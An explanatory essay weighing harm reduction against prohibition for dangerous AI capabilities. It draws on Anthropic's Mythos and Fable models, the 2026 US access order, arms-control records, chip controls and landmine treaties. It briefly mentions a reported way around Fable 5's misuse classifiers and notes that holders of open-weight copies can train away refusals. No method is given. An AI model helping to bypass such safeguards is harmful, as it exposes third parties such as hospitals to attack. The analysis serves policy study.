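# Harm Reduction or Prohibition: Two Strategies for Governing Dangerous AI Capabilities

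## What harm reduction and prohibition mean for a dangerous capability

Harm reduction means accepting that an activity or capability will continue and trying to lessen the damage it does. Prohibition means forbidding a capability, a use or an outcome, whatever precautions anyone takes. Governments have chosen between the two, or mixed them, for narcotics, landmines and cluster munitions, and they now face the same choice over autonomous weapons and the most capable AI models. Much of the argument is about how much harm to expect under each policy, which depends on whether a ban would hold.

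### One model under both strategies

Most software contains flaws, and an intruder can exploit some of them to take over a machine. An AI model that finds such flaws quickly is as useful to criminals as it is to the people who maintain the software and can repair it. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic withheld such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, firms such as Apple, Google and Microsoft got early access, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix their own flaws first. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was admitting about 150 more organisations. Anthropic was moving quickly because it expected many other developers to have comparable models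 within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards. That expectation is the usual premise of harm reduction. If others will develop the capability anyway, withholding one model only delays the danger, and the harm depends on how many flaws defenders repair in the meantime.

On June 9 Anthropic released a successor in two forms, Mythos 5 for vetted defenders and Fable 5 for everybody. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has classifiers attached. These are separate AI systems that check for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. The company also began to keep business customers' traffic for 30 days to spot attacks. It thought complete protection was probably impossible, so it aimed to make bypassing the classifiers slow and costly enough that it could catch attackers before they did large-scale damage.

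Three days later the US government took the other course and ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users. It understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying the same standard to every developer would in effect halt new releases across the industry. The first objection is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what other available tools already make possible. Anthropic had an interest in making this objection, and outsiders had little to check it against at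 the time because the government's letter did not specify the security concern.

### Where harm reduction comes from

The term "harm reduction" comes from drug policy. *A qualitative exploration of harm reduction in practice* traces the approach to the Netherlands in the 1970s, when the government began to recognise that strict enforcement of drug laws was doing social and political harm. The approach spread in the 1980s in response to HIV, which people who inject drugs can catch from shared needles. Programmes handed out sterile syringes without requiring abstinence. *Barriers to the dissemination of four harm reduction strategies* defines harm reduction as any effort to minimise the bad consequences of substance use, for users, their families, their communities or society, without requiring that the use stop. The idea was soon applied beyond illegal drugs. Single (1996), in *Harm Reduction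 as an Alcohol-Prevention Strategy*, gave the example of pub glasses that break into fine particles instead of sharp pieces, which makes injuries in fights less severe without preventing the fights.

The analogy with AI is weak in some important respects. A clean syringe helps protect other people from infection, but it protects its user first, so the user has a good reason to take it. The harm from a hacking model falls mainly on third parties, such as a hospital whose records an attacker has locked, and the user may want that harm. Safeguards on a model therefore have to work against some of its users, who will look for ways round them. A single failure can also do more harm with AI. HIV infection is irreversible for the person who catches it, but a needle exchange that fails one client can learn from the mistake and go on helping the rest. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson,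 Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews literature that includes work on AI systems that could do large-scale or irreversible harm. A safeguard that works 99 times in 100 would serve a clinic well but may not be good enough for such systems.

### What a prohibition can target

A prohibition in the full sense has no end date and makes no exception for careful people. A moratorium is a prohibition that lasts for a set time or until a stated condition is met. A restriction leaves the activity lawful but limits who may engage in it, where, or how. These categories overlap in practice. The June order was worded as a restriction on who could use two models, but in effect it banned everyone from using them. It also worked like a moratorium, because officials told Anthropic that they would lift it once the company had dealt with their security concerns (Fortune, 2026). They lifted it on June 30.

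Prohibitions also differ in what they aim at. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, sorted the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China into three kinds:

- A *capability prohibition* targets what a system can do, regardless of how anyone uses it. A rule against releasing any model that can break into a secured network by itself would be one. To enforce it, somebody has to test models before release.
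- A *use prohibition* targets a particular application, regardless of what else the system can do. The EU's AI Act, for example, has a ban that covers inferring people's political opinions from biometric data. Enforcement means policing conduct.
- An *outcome prohibition* targets a harmful result, regardless of design or intent. A rule that no AI system may cause a power grid to fail would belong here, and it relies on incident reports and on liability after the event.

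Authorities could ban models that can find software flaws, or ban only the use of these models to break into other people's systems. The same skill is useful for both repairing and attacking software, so banning the capability would also take the tool away from defenders. Banning only break-ins would let defenders keep using it, but authorities could act only after someone had misused a model.

Legislators have mostly prohibited uses of AI. Of the 127 prohibitions in the collection, Schwab and colleagues classed 90 as aimed at a use, 24 at a capability and 13 at an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions. Only one prohibition concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capability, which worried the US government in June. None of the 127 defines a capability threshold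 at which it takes effect.

Most of the absolute bans (27 of 39) specify no means of detecting a breach. Many of these are in criminal statutes or ethics charters, which leave detection to complaints and ordinary policing. Conditional bans, which forbid something unless certain conditions hold, mostly belong to regulatory systems that already have supervisors. This evidence covers only legal texts, and a mechanism they specify may go unused. The count also leaves out military and national-security law, which may contain some of the missing bans.

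### Development, possession, release and use

A rule can also apply at different stages of a capability's life. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a Canadian study of disarmament, describes arms control as covering the development, testing, production, stockpiling or use of weapons. A treaty may start with one stage and leave the rest for later. The 1925 Geneva Protocol limited the use of chemical and biological weapons, but the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the whole category of biological weapons, did not open for signature until 1972.

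With AI, a rule on development would stop or limit the training of a model. A rule on possession would govern who may hold the trained model, including a developer that runs it only on its own computers. A rule on release would govern who outside the company gets access, and a rule on use would govern what they may do with it. A rule at an earlier stage leaves the regulator fewer people to watch, but it also prevents more of the harmless or valuable uses along with the dangerous ones.

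Laws on development and release usually single out frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Capabilities improve over time, so a statute needs a fixed proxy for them. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training computation. This is easy to check but imperfect, since a developer with better methods can build an equally capable model with less computation.

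A developer's control over a model after release depends on how people access it. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because customers used it through servers that the company or its partners ran. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights. Whoever holds a copy can run it without the developer's classifiers and can try to train away its refusals. The developer cannot recall these copies, so any later prohibition has to reach each person who holds one.

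### Treaties and the laws of war

National rules mostly stop at the border, and the main alternative for weapons is a treaty. A treaty binds only the states that have formally agreed to it. No state that owns nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Supporters of such treaties hope that they will also create stigma, a shared disapproval that discourages even states outside the ban from using the weapon.

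Where states negotiate affects what they can agree on. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with separate protocols for different weapons, works by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule. States that want to go further can leave the forum and write a treaty among themselves, as supporters of a landmine ban did with the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. Project Ploughshares describes a similar move over explosive weapons in towns and cities. An attempt to address these weapons at a CCW conference failed in 2016. After a separate conference in Austria in 2019, Ireland offered to host talks on a political declaration. Negotiating separately gets the willing states a stronger text, but usually without the military powers whose conduct they most want to change. A consensus forum keeps those powers in the negotiations, but the result is a weak rule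 or none.

The weapons treaties build on the general laws of war, also known as international humanitarian law. The basic rule for attackers is distinction, which requires them to tell civilians from combatants and to attack only combatants and other military targets. Much of the case against landmines and autonomous weapons rests on doubt about whether soldiers can follow this rule with a weapon that goes off, or picks its target, without a human making the decision.

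### Side effects and mixed policies

Three side effects often come up in disputes between the two strategies. One is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk because something has made the consequences less severe, or seem so. A developer that trusts its classifiers may release a more dangerous model than it would have without them. Another is legitimation, which occurs when regulating a practice makes it look acceptable. Critics raised this objection to needle exchange early on, and *Harm reduction workforce, behavioral health, and service delivery in the USA* lists the fear of condoning drug use among the main reasons why needle exchange remains controversial in the United States.

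A problem for prohibition is displacement, the shift of a forbidden activity to people or places outside the rule's reach. When the June order ended, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that China was still releasing open-weight models that rivalled Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-best public model. An American order to an American company does not restrict those models.

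Few policies are purely harm reduction or purely prohibition. Drug policy specialists disagree about whether harm reduction and abstinence are alternatives, and *The effectiveness of abstinence‐based and harm reduction‐based interventions* points out that methadone, a substitute for heroin, can count as either, since the long-term aim may be a smaller dose or none. In talks on autonomous weapons, many states favour a two-tier approach that would ban some systems and restrict the rest. The bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines are at the prohibition end of the range. Jackson and colleagues write that these bans rest on the claim that some risks are intolerable and call for prohibition rather than management.

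AI policy in 2026 has mostly fallen between harm reduction and prohibition. The US government gave up its June order in exchange for promises of harm reduction. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reported that Anthropic promised to find and fix security problems, to contribute to standards for later models, and to tell officials about malicious activity. In November, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the company imposed a moratorium on its own general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that developers need to slow down. He added that Anthropic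 would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

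## How to judge whether a capability can be stopped

Harm reduction is usually based on the premise that a dangerous capability will arrive anyway, so choosing between it and prohibition requires estimating whether a ban would hold. For powerful AI, the best-known answer from a developer is that a ban would not hold.

### The argument from inevitability

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. It also explains why Anthropic builds AI despite thinking it may be dangerous. If powerful AI "is coming regardless", the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave the frontier to less careful ones. It calls this "a calculated bet".

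In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Amodei argued that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost follows from having enough data and computing power, so if one company refuses to build it, others will do so nearly as fast. He added that if every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian states would keep going, because the technology has enormous economic and military value and nobody has a way to enforce a halt.

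On this view, a careful developer that abstains affects who builds powerful AI but not whether anybody does. The rest of the argument concerns what it gains by taking part. Amodei wrote in November that the size of the risk depends on choices such as how developers train a model, what safeguards they attach and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He also thinks a careful company changes how its rivals behave. He asks recruits to tell the firms they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he reports that those firms then become much more interested in that practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

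There is good evidence that one company cannot stop frontier AI by itself. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The claim that nobody can stop it, even governments acting together, is much bigger and deserves less confidence. Amodei's evidence for it was the lack of an enforcement mechanism and American policymakers' refusal to adopt even modest measures. Both were political conditions at the start of 2026, which governments could change. Amodei's own position had changed by September, when he was calling on the whole industry to slow down.

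The claim that Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces harm on balance is harder to check, because doing so requires weighing the practices that spread to other companies against the acceleration of AI development. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer.

### Comparing expected harm

A small calculation shows how much depends on whether a ban would hold. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let H be the harm that dangerous use would do with no safeguards. P<sub>b</sub> is the chance of dangerous use under a ban, P<sub>t</sub> is the chance if the government tolerates the capability, and s is the share of the harm that safeguards remove. Expected harm is then:

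- under a ban, P<sub>b</sub> × H
- under tolerance with safeguards, P<sub>t</sub> × (1 − s) × H

Tolerance does less harm when s is greater than 1 − P<sub>b</sub>/P<sub>t</sub>. H cancels out, so people who disagree about how bad the harm would be can still agree on which policy is better.

| Case | P<sub>b</sub> | P<sub>t</sub> | Harm if the ban fails | Tolerance wins if s is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
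| Fairly effective ban | 0.5 | 0.9 | H | 44% |
| Leaky ban | 0.9 | 0.95 | H | 5% |
| Fairly effective ban with displacement | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 × H | 17% |
| Leaky ban with displacement | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.5 × H | any value, even zero |

Safeguards have to remove nearly half of the harm to do better than the ban in the first case, but almost any safeguard is enough in the second. The last two cases add displacement. They assume that a ban drives the work to developers with weaker safeguards, so that dangerous use does 1.5 times the harm. This lowers the first threshold from 44% to 1 − (1.5 × 0.5)/0.9, or about 17%.

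People who believe in inevitability therefore set a very low bar for safeguards, and a mistake about P<sub>b</sub> can lead to much more harm. Suppose officials think a ban would be easy to evade and accept safeguards that remove 20% of the harm. If the ban would have reduced the risk to 0.5, compared with 0.9 under tolerance, their policy produces expected harm of 0.72 × H, which is 44% more than the 0.5 × H under a ban. Officials who overrate a ban make the opposite mistake and drive the activity into hiding for little gain.

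The comparison leaves out the capability's benefits, which favour tolerance. It also treats P<sub>t</sub> as fixed, which leaves out moral hazard.

### What a delay is worth

If dangerous use is certain even under a ban, P<sub>b</sub> equals 1 and the formula favours tolerance (or a tie) even with no safeguards. But the formula doesn't account for time. Suppose a capability would do 10 units of harm a year over the next 20 years, and today's safeguards remove 30% of it. Tolerating it from the start leads to 140 units of harm. A ban that collapses after three years leaves 17 years of harm, or 119 units. If defenders use the three years to develop safeguards that remove 60%, the total falls to 68. Some of that gain could come without a ban, because developers also learn from running a product. If they would have reached 60% just as quickly while selling it, the ban prevents only the 21 units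 of harm from the first three years.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) suspects that people who worry about AI often treat any finite quantity as zero or infinity. If nobody can stall AI forever, they count a temporary delay as no delay, and if a regulation would miss some dangerous projects, they call it worthless. Grace considers this a bad mental habit but acknowledges that this description of them may be unfair.

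The value of a delay also depends on when it comes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that period were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. They could not deceive anyone significantly or act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models show both how to build AI well and what can go wrong, and that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He also recognizes that waiting can harm people, as his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

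How long a measure lasts can be a poor guide to how much it delays dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next large training run would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. If companies instead had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each improved model to build better ones, that would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore thinks developers should pause first and governments should try hard for an international deal, with development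 resuming only if China seems determined to race whatever happens.

### Where the comparison fails

Expected harm is a reasonable measure for damage that comes from many small incidents, such as fraud or theft, but a poor one when a single event could do irreparable damage. A safeguard that stops each attempt at misuse with 99% probability, independently of the others, prevents about 99% of fraud losses. But if one success is enough for a catastrophe, 100 attempts still carry a 63% chance of catastrophe (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>), so the safeguard removes only about a third of the risk.

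Harm reduction also depends on learning from failures, which may be impossible if the harm is irreversible. A ban is easier to reverse than an open-weight release, which a government cannot undo. The comparison of the two policies does not include this advantage of a ban.

### The record of arms control

One way to estimate P<sub>b</sub> is to look at earlier bans. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a Center for a New American Security study, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) list 44 attempts to control weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They record the type of rule, its legal status and its motive, and count an attempt as a success if it restrained what states built, deployed or used. By their count, 25 succeeded, some with exceptions. Four had mixed results, three were short-lived, three later collapsed and six failed.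 They give no verdict on the three oldest.

Scharre and Lamberth explain the pattern by how much states want a control and whether it can work. How much they want it depends mostly on how the weapon's military value compares with its perceived horror. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but they are decisive in war, so the states that have them keep them. Gas has some military value, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in masks. For most states, that advantage does not outweigh the suffering gas causes and the fear that the enemy will reply in kind. This fear restrains states in wartime far more than the law does, and Scharre and Lamberth found that whether an agreement was legally binding made little or no difference to its success.

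Whether a control can work depends on how clear the limit is, whether states can keep to it in practice, whether they can see what others are doing, and how many of them have to agree. Complete bans have done better than rules on use, but the table has only three rules on use, covering submarines, landmines and incendiary weapons. Two failed and one had mixed success. States accepted limits on submarine warfare between the world wars, but these proved impractical in combat and compliance collapsed. Restraint in bombing cities also collapsed in the Second World War. Hitler initially avoided bombing British cities for fear of retaliation. Then German aircraft hit central London by mistake, and Britain responded in kind.

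A ban can also fail if its drafters define a new technology too narrowly. In 1899 states banned gas delivered by projectiles, but in the First World War Germany released it from canisters. Scharre and Lamberth therefore recommend that early bans focus on a weapon's intended purpose, as the ban on lasers intended to blind people does.

The record of 25 successes in 44 cases does not give the odds that a ban on powerful AI would work. The list contains only controls that somebody attempted, so it omits any weapon so useful that nobody tried to restrain it. The paper describes arms control as the exception. Many of the successes required states to give up little, such as saw-toothed bayonets, bullets whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, or weapons on the Moon. Some of these weapons might have stayed unused without any rule. The cases also overlap, since two of the successes come from the Outer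 Space Treaty. The paper's explanation is based on these same cases, so they cannot independently test it.

By the same criteria, the prospects for banning powerful AI are mixed. Its very high value counts heavily against a ban. A ban would also be hard to define, since "no AI" is much vaguer than "no gas". Scharre and Lamberth think states could not ban all military AI but might agree to limits on particular uses. The main point in favour of a ban is that only a few countries are at the frontier.

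### Valuable technologies that people held back

The research group AI Impacts looked for harder cases, in which people held back from something valuable. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises three: nuclear power, deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines, and geoengineering (large-scale intervention to cool the climate). The value at stake was hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars. Korzekwa's main explanation is that social norms can hold back a technology, especially when enforceable regulation supports them, and that scientists have unusual influence early on.

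Geoengineering has the most striking estimated payoff of the three. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could stop or reverse global warming for $1–10 billion a year, against worldwide benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Large countries hold back because nobody has done enough research to know that the risks are small. That research has not happened because most climate scientists oppose it, which makes funding scarce, and because some environmental groups campaign against particular experiments. But most of the benefit is decades away, so the temptation may still grow.

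Nuclear power shows how limits on deployment can slow development. Plants became cheaper as companies built more of them, until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to cut construction and the industry learned more slowly as a result. The same could happen to AI if a ban on release cut off developers' revenue, but the effect would probably be weaker because developers can keep using unreleased models in their own research.

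These cases also have a selection problem. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people did not pursue a technology despite the rewards, so it cannot show how often they gave in. Grace offers a longer list of valuable technologies that caution has slowed, including human cloning and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators barred human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. This list is also a collection of examples, some of them guesses. Such lists refute the claim that people always build rewarding technologies, but they are little help in estimating how likely restraint is in a new case.

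Korzekwa's largest doubt is about who would have gained. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which no company can sell, and it is unclear how much Pfizer would have earned from a vaccine that arrived two months sooner. With AI, customers pay the developer directly. The same doubt applies to the phase-out of CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. *What does it take to ban a thing?*, a forum post whose author disclaims expertise, reports that eighteen companies made most of the world's supply, and that CFCs accounted for only 3% of sales at DuPont, the largest producer. It adds that DuPont came to support a ban once it had a substitute to sell. Frontier AI also has few producers, but it is the main business of some of them and has no obvious substitute.

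A forecast is better evidence, because nobody could choose it for its result. In the early 1960s President Kennedy warned that by the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, counts only ten states that have ever acquired them, although dozens could have, and one of the ten, South Africa, gave them up. Kennedy's well-informed prediction was wrong partly because of treaties, inspections and export controls. Scharre and Lamberth add that nuclear weapons are hard to build. Similar export controls have worked less well for technology that was easier to get, such as drones.

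### The closing window

Much of this evidence treats feasibility as a property of the technology. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that it also depends on when governments act. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The paper, published in August, examines what could take away governments' ability to restrain AI later, and leaves open whether they should restrain it now.

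Barnett starts with a possible regime in which states would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that would undermine the limit, and verify one another's compliance. The paper then identifies 15 ways such a regime could become costly or impossible, and rates how reversible each is.

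| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Ways to defeat chip monitoring |
| Training limits | More efficient algorithms; new methods, including longer running of models | Training spread over many small clusters; failed limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can run autonomously | | |
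| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of verification; weak enforcement |

Algorithmic progress is the clearest example of why timing matters. Estimates imply that it reduces the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A government that set the right limit on computation today would have to cut it 27-fold after three years at the slow rate, or 216,000-fold at the fast rate. Eventually somebody might be able to train a dangerous model on a single consumer chip, and no government could monitor all of those.

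Political factors also affect whether a capability can be stopped. Investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that capabilities will keep improving, and the more the economy and the armed forces come to rely on AI, the more a halt would harm them.

Nobody knows where the point of no return lies for any of these, and Barnett thinks governments may recognise one only after passing it. He therefore recommends preparations that cause little disruption now, such as tracking AI chips, keeping their production concentrated and talking to China. The reasoning is persuasive even for someone who does not want a ban today, since keeping the option open is worthwhile if the burden is small. Its weakness is that the ratings are one author's judgement, with no dates or probabilities. Advice to act before the evidence is clear could also justify precautions at almost any time, so much depends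 on how small the burden really is. One of the precautions, limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, would burden those buyers even if they could rent computing power instead.

In terms of the earlier comparison, Barnett claims that P<sub>b</sub> rises over time. A ban that would halve the risk today might barely lower it in five years, and tolerance would then be the better policy largely because governments had waited.

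### Chips and weights

The best reason to think that governments could restrain AI today is that the most powerful chips are physical, expensive and rare. Vermeer finds that governments have had far more success controlling physical things than information. A few factories make nearly all of these chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in a small number of large data centres. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which is hard to hide.

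A trained model is information that can be copied. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a cluster of only a few chips can run such a model. Even if the developer deleted the model, other states could not confirm that no copies remained. Barnett therefore argues for stopping a dangerous capability before anyone trains a model that has it. Containing the model afterwards would require monitoring even small clusters.

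Chip controls still have some effect after a model is released. Running one copy takes little compute, but some dangerous uses may need very long runs, and Barnett notes that these might be feasible only on large clusters that governments already monitor. Controls can also widen the gap between countries. Amodei argued in January that denying chips and chipmaking equipment to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. If Chinese developers are 6 to 12 months behind and keep releasing their weights, an American ban on its own would keep a capability out of public hands for about that long. A longer delay would require tighter chip controls or an agreement with China.

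### How belief in inevitability can fulfil itself

If the main reason to build a dangerous system is that others will build it, then everyone who builds it for that reason gives others more reason to do so. Similarly, a government that thinks restraint is hopeless has no reason to track chips or fund research on monitoring them, and a few years later it has no means of restraint. Grace saw this attitude among people worried about AI, who tended to answer "of course not" to the idea of slowing it down and then stopped thinking about it. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, some critics see talk of inevitability as part of a politics that silences resistance.

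How much the rivals' beliefs about one another matter depends on what they want. If each would stop as long as the others did, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game. The outcome then depends on what each expects the others to do, so a credible way to check on one another could be enough to change it. If each would rather keep building no matter what the others do, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and changing expectations achieves nothing without enforcement. Amodei's picture of authoritarian states that would keep going fits the prisoner's dilemma. Lifland's proposal to pause and then negotiate is partly a way to find out which game the United States and China are in, but the pause would use up some of the American lead even if the talks failed.

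## Landmines: safer mines or no mines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it, touches it or comes near it, whether that person is a soldier or a farmer, and many designs still work decades after a war ends. Governments tried both strategies on these mines within two years. In May 1996 they agreed, through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), on rules meant to make the mines less dangerous to civilians. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty to get rid of them. Both treaties remain in force, so landmines allow an unusually direct comparison of harm reduction and prohibition, although wars have affected casualty figures at least as much as either treaty has.

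### The standard for a safer mine

The 1996 agreement, Amended Protocol II, regulates the design of mines as well as where armies lay them. Deminers search mainly with metal detectors, which can miss a mine made almost entirely of plastic. The protocol therefore forbids the use of anti-personnel mines that give a weaker signal than 8 grams of iron in a single piece. Armies could still lay older plastic mines if they first attached enough metal to them.

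The other standard concerns how long a mine stays dangerous. It covers all remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, which aircraft or artillery scatter over an area without anyone knowing exactly where each one lands. Each mine needs two mechanisms:

- *Self-destruction* blows the mine up after a set time. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- *Self-deactivation* is the back-up. An essential part, such as a battery, runs down for good and leaves the mine unable to fire. With both mechanisms together, at most 1 in 1,000 activated mines may still work after 120 days.

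Suppose an army scatters 10,000 mines and all of them activate. Every one may be live during the first weeks. After 30 days at most 1,000 are left, and after 120 days at most 10 still work. If the full 1,000 survive the first stage, the back-up has to disable 990 of them, or 99%. Those 990 can no longer go off as mines, but they still contain explosive and look the same as the 10 live ones, so a clearance team has to treat all 1,000 as dangerous.

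Hand-laid mines may last indefinitely if the army marks, fences and guards the area, and clears it before leaving. Outside such areas, they must meet the same time limits as scattered mines. States could also delay compliance for their existing mines by up to nine years.

### The military case

Armies use mines to slow attackers and steer them towards ground that the defenders can cover with fire. Anti-personnel mines also stop enemy soldiers from walking into an anti-tank minefield and lifting the mines by hand. A commander usually needs this protection for hours or days. A mine that lasts for 30 years adds little protection and gets in the way of the commander's own troops when they advance. Self-destruction is therefore useful to the army that pays for it, much as a clean syringe is useful to the person who injects. This makes it easier to persuade armies to adopt self-destruction than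 a safeguard that protects only civilians.

American policy relies on this distinction. The United States calls mines with both mechanisms "non-persistent" and has long argued that they cause little of the humanitarian problem. President Clinton championed a ban early on, but the country never joined one because, according to Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, it held that it still needed mines on the Korean peninsula. Later presidents kept changing the rules:

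| Year | President | Policy on anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | George W. Bush | No persistent mines after 2010; non-persistent mines allowed anywhere |
| 2014 | Obama | No use outside the Korean peninsula |
| 2020 | Trump | Non-persistent mines allowed anywhere again |
| 2022 | Biden | Korean limit restored |
| 2025 | Trump | Korean limit dropped again |

American practice changed much less. The Arms Control Association reports one isolated use (in Afghanistan in 2002), no new production, and no transfers until 2024, when the Biden administration sent mines to Ukraine. The administration defended those transfers on harm-reduction grounds, saying the mines needed battery power to explode and would become inert within two weeks.

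### Why campaigners rejected it

A mine that meets the standard is still indiscriminate while it is active. In the example, 10,000 live mines could lie in fields and on paths for up to a month, and nothing in their design would protect a civilian who walked there.

The time limits are also design standards, and mines may perform worse in the field. The US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2002 that American forces had scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. At the Pentagon's claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000, about a dozen would have failed. A contractor clearing part of Kuwait reported finding more than a thousand that had failed. One contractor's count is weak evidence of the general failure rate, but it shows why campaigners did not want to rely on the manufacturers' figures.

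Coverage was a bigger problem. By the previous section's comparison of expected harm, a safeguard that removes 99.9% of the long-term danger would beat almost any ban, but only if nearly all the mines in use have it. The mines that were injuring people in Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan were mostly cheap and long-lived, and the armies and rebels who laid such mines had little reason to pay for electronics. If only a fifth of newly laid mines had the safeguard, it would remove about 20% of the long-term harm, and a ban that cut the laying of mines by more than a fifth would do better.

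A ban is also easier to check. If a soldier lays an anti-personnel mine for a state that has joined the ban, the state has broken the rule. Under Amended Protocol II, an observer would have to know when the mine was made, how its fuse works and whether the field was fenced. Campaigners also hoped that a simple rule would create more stigma than a technical one.

### Leaving the consensus forum

The CCW operates by consensus, so states that wanted to keep landmines could block a ban. Natalie Nunn, a lawyer who specialises in the laws of war, calls Amended Protocol II "unquestionably a humanitarian improvement" in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026). But she argues that the consensus rule can make the CCW a limit on how far regulation goes.

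Five months after the protocol, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, held a strategy conference in Ottawa with 50 states and 24 observers. He closed it by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished ban, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). In what became known as the Ottawa Process, small and middle-sized powers that already agreed with one another worked with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of charities and activists. Austria drafted a text, and the states negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, so no single country could block it.

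At the Oslo talks, the United States set four conditions for joining the mine ban treaty: an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay, permission to keep the anti-personnel mines it packs with anti-tank mines, and a right to withdraw if attacked. The other states refused, and the United States left the talks. Russia and China did not join either, so the treaty did not cover the three most powerful armies.

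| | Amended Protocol II (1996) | Mine Ban Treaty (1997) |
|---|---|---|
| Use of anti-personnel mines | Lawful under conditions | Forbidden |
| Production and stockpiling | Lawful | Forbidden |
| Existing stocks | No duty to destroy them | Destroy within 4 years |
| Mined land | Clear or maintain minefields after the fighting, with no fixed deadline | Clear within 10 years, with extensions on request |
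| United States, Russia and China | Bound | Not bound |

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, make, obtain, store or hand over anti-personnel mines, and the treaty allows no reservations. Despite its name, it does not cover anti-vehicle mines or mines that a soldier sets off by remote control, and it lets members keep a few live mines for training. Landmine Monitor (2025), an annual report that the campaign publishes, found that 62 members keep mines for this purpose, including Bangladesh and Finland, which each hold more than 12,000.

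### Stockpiles and cleared land

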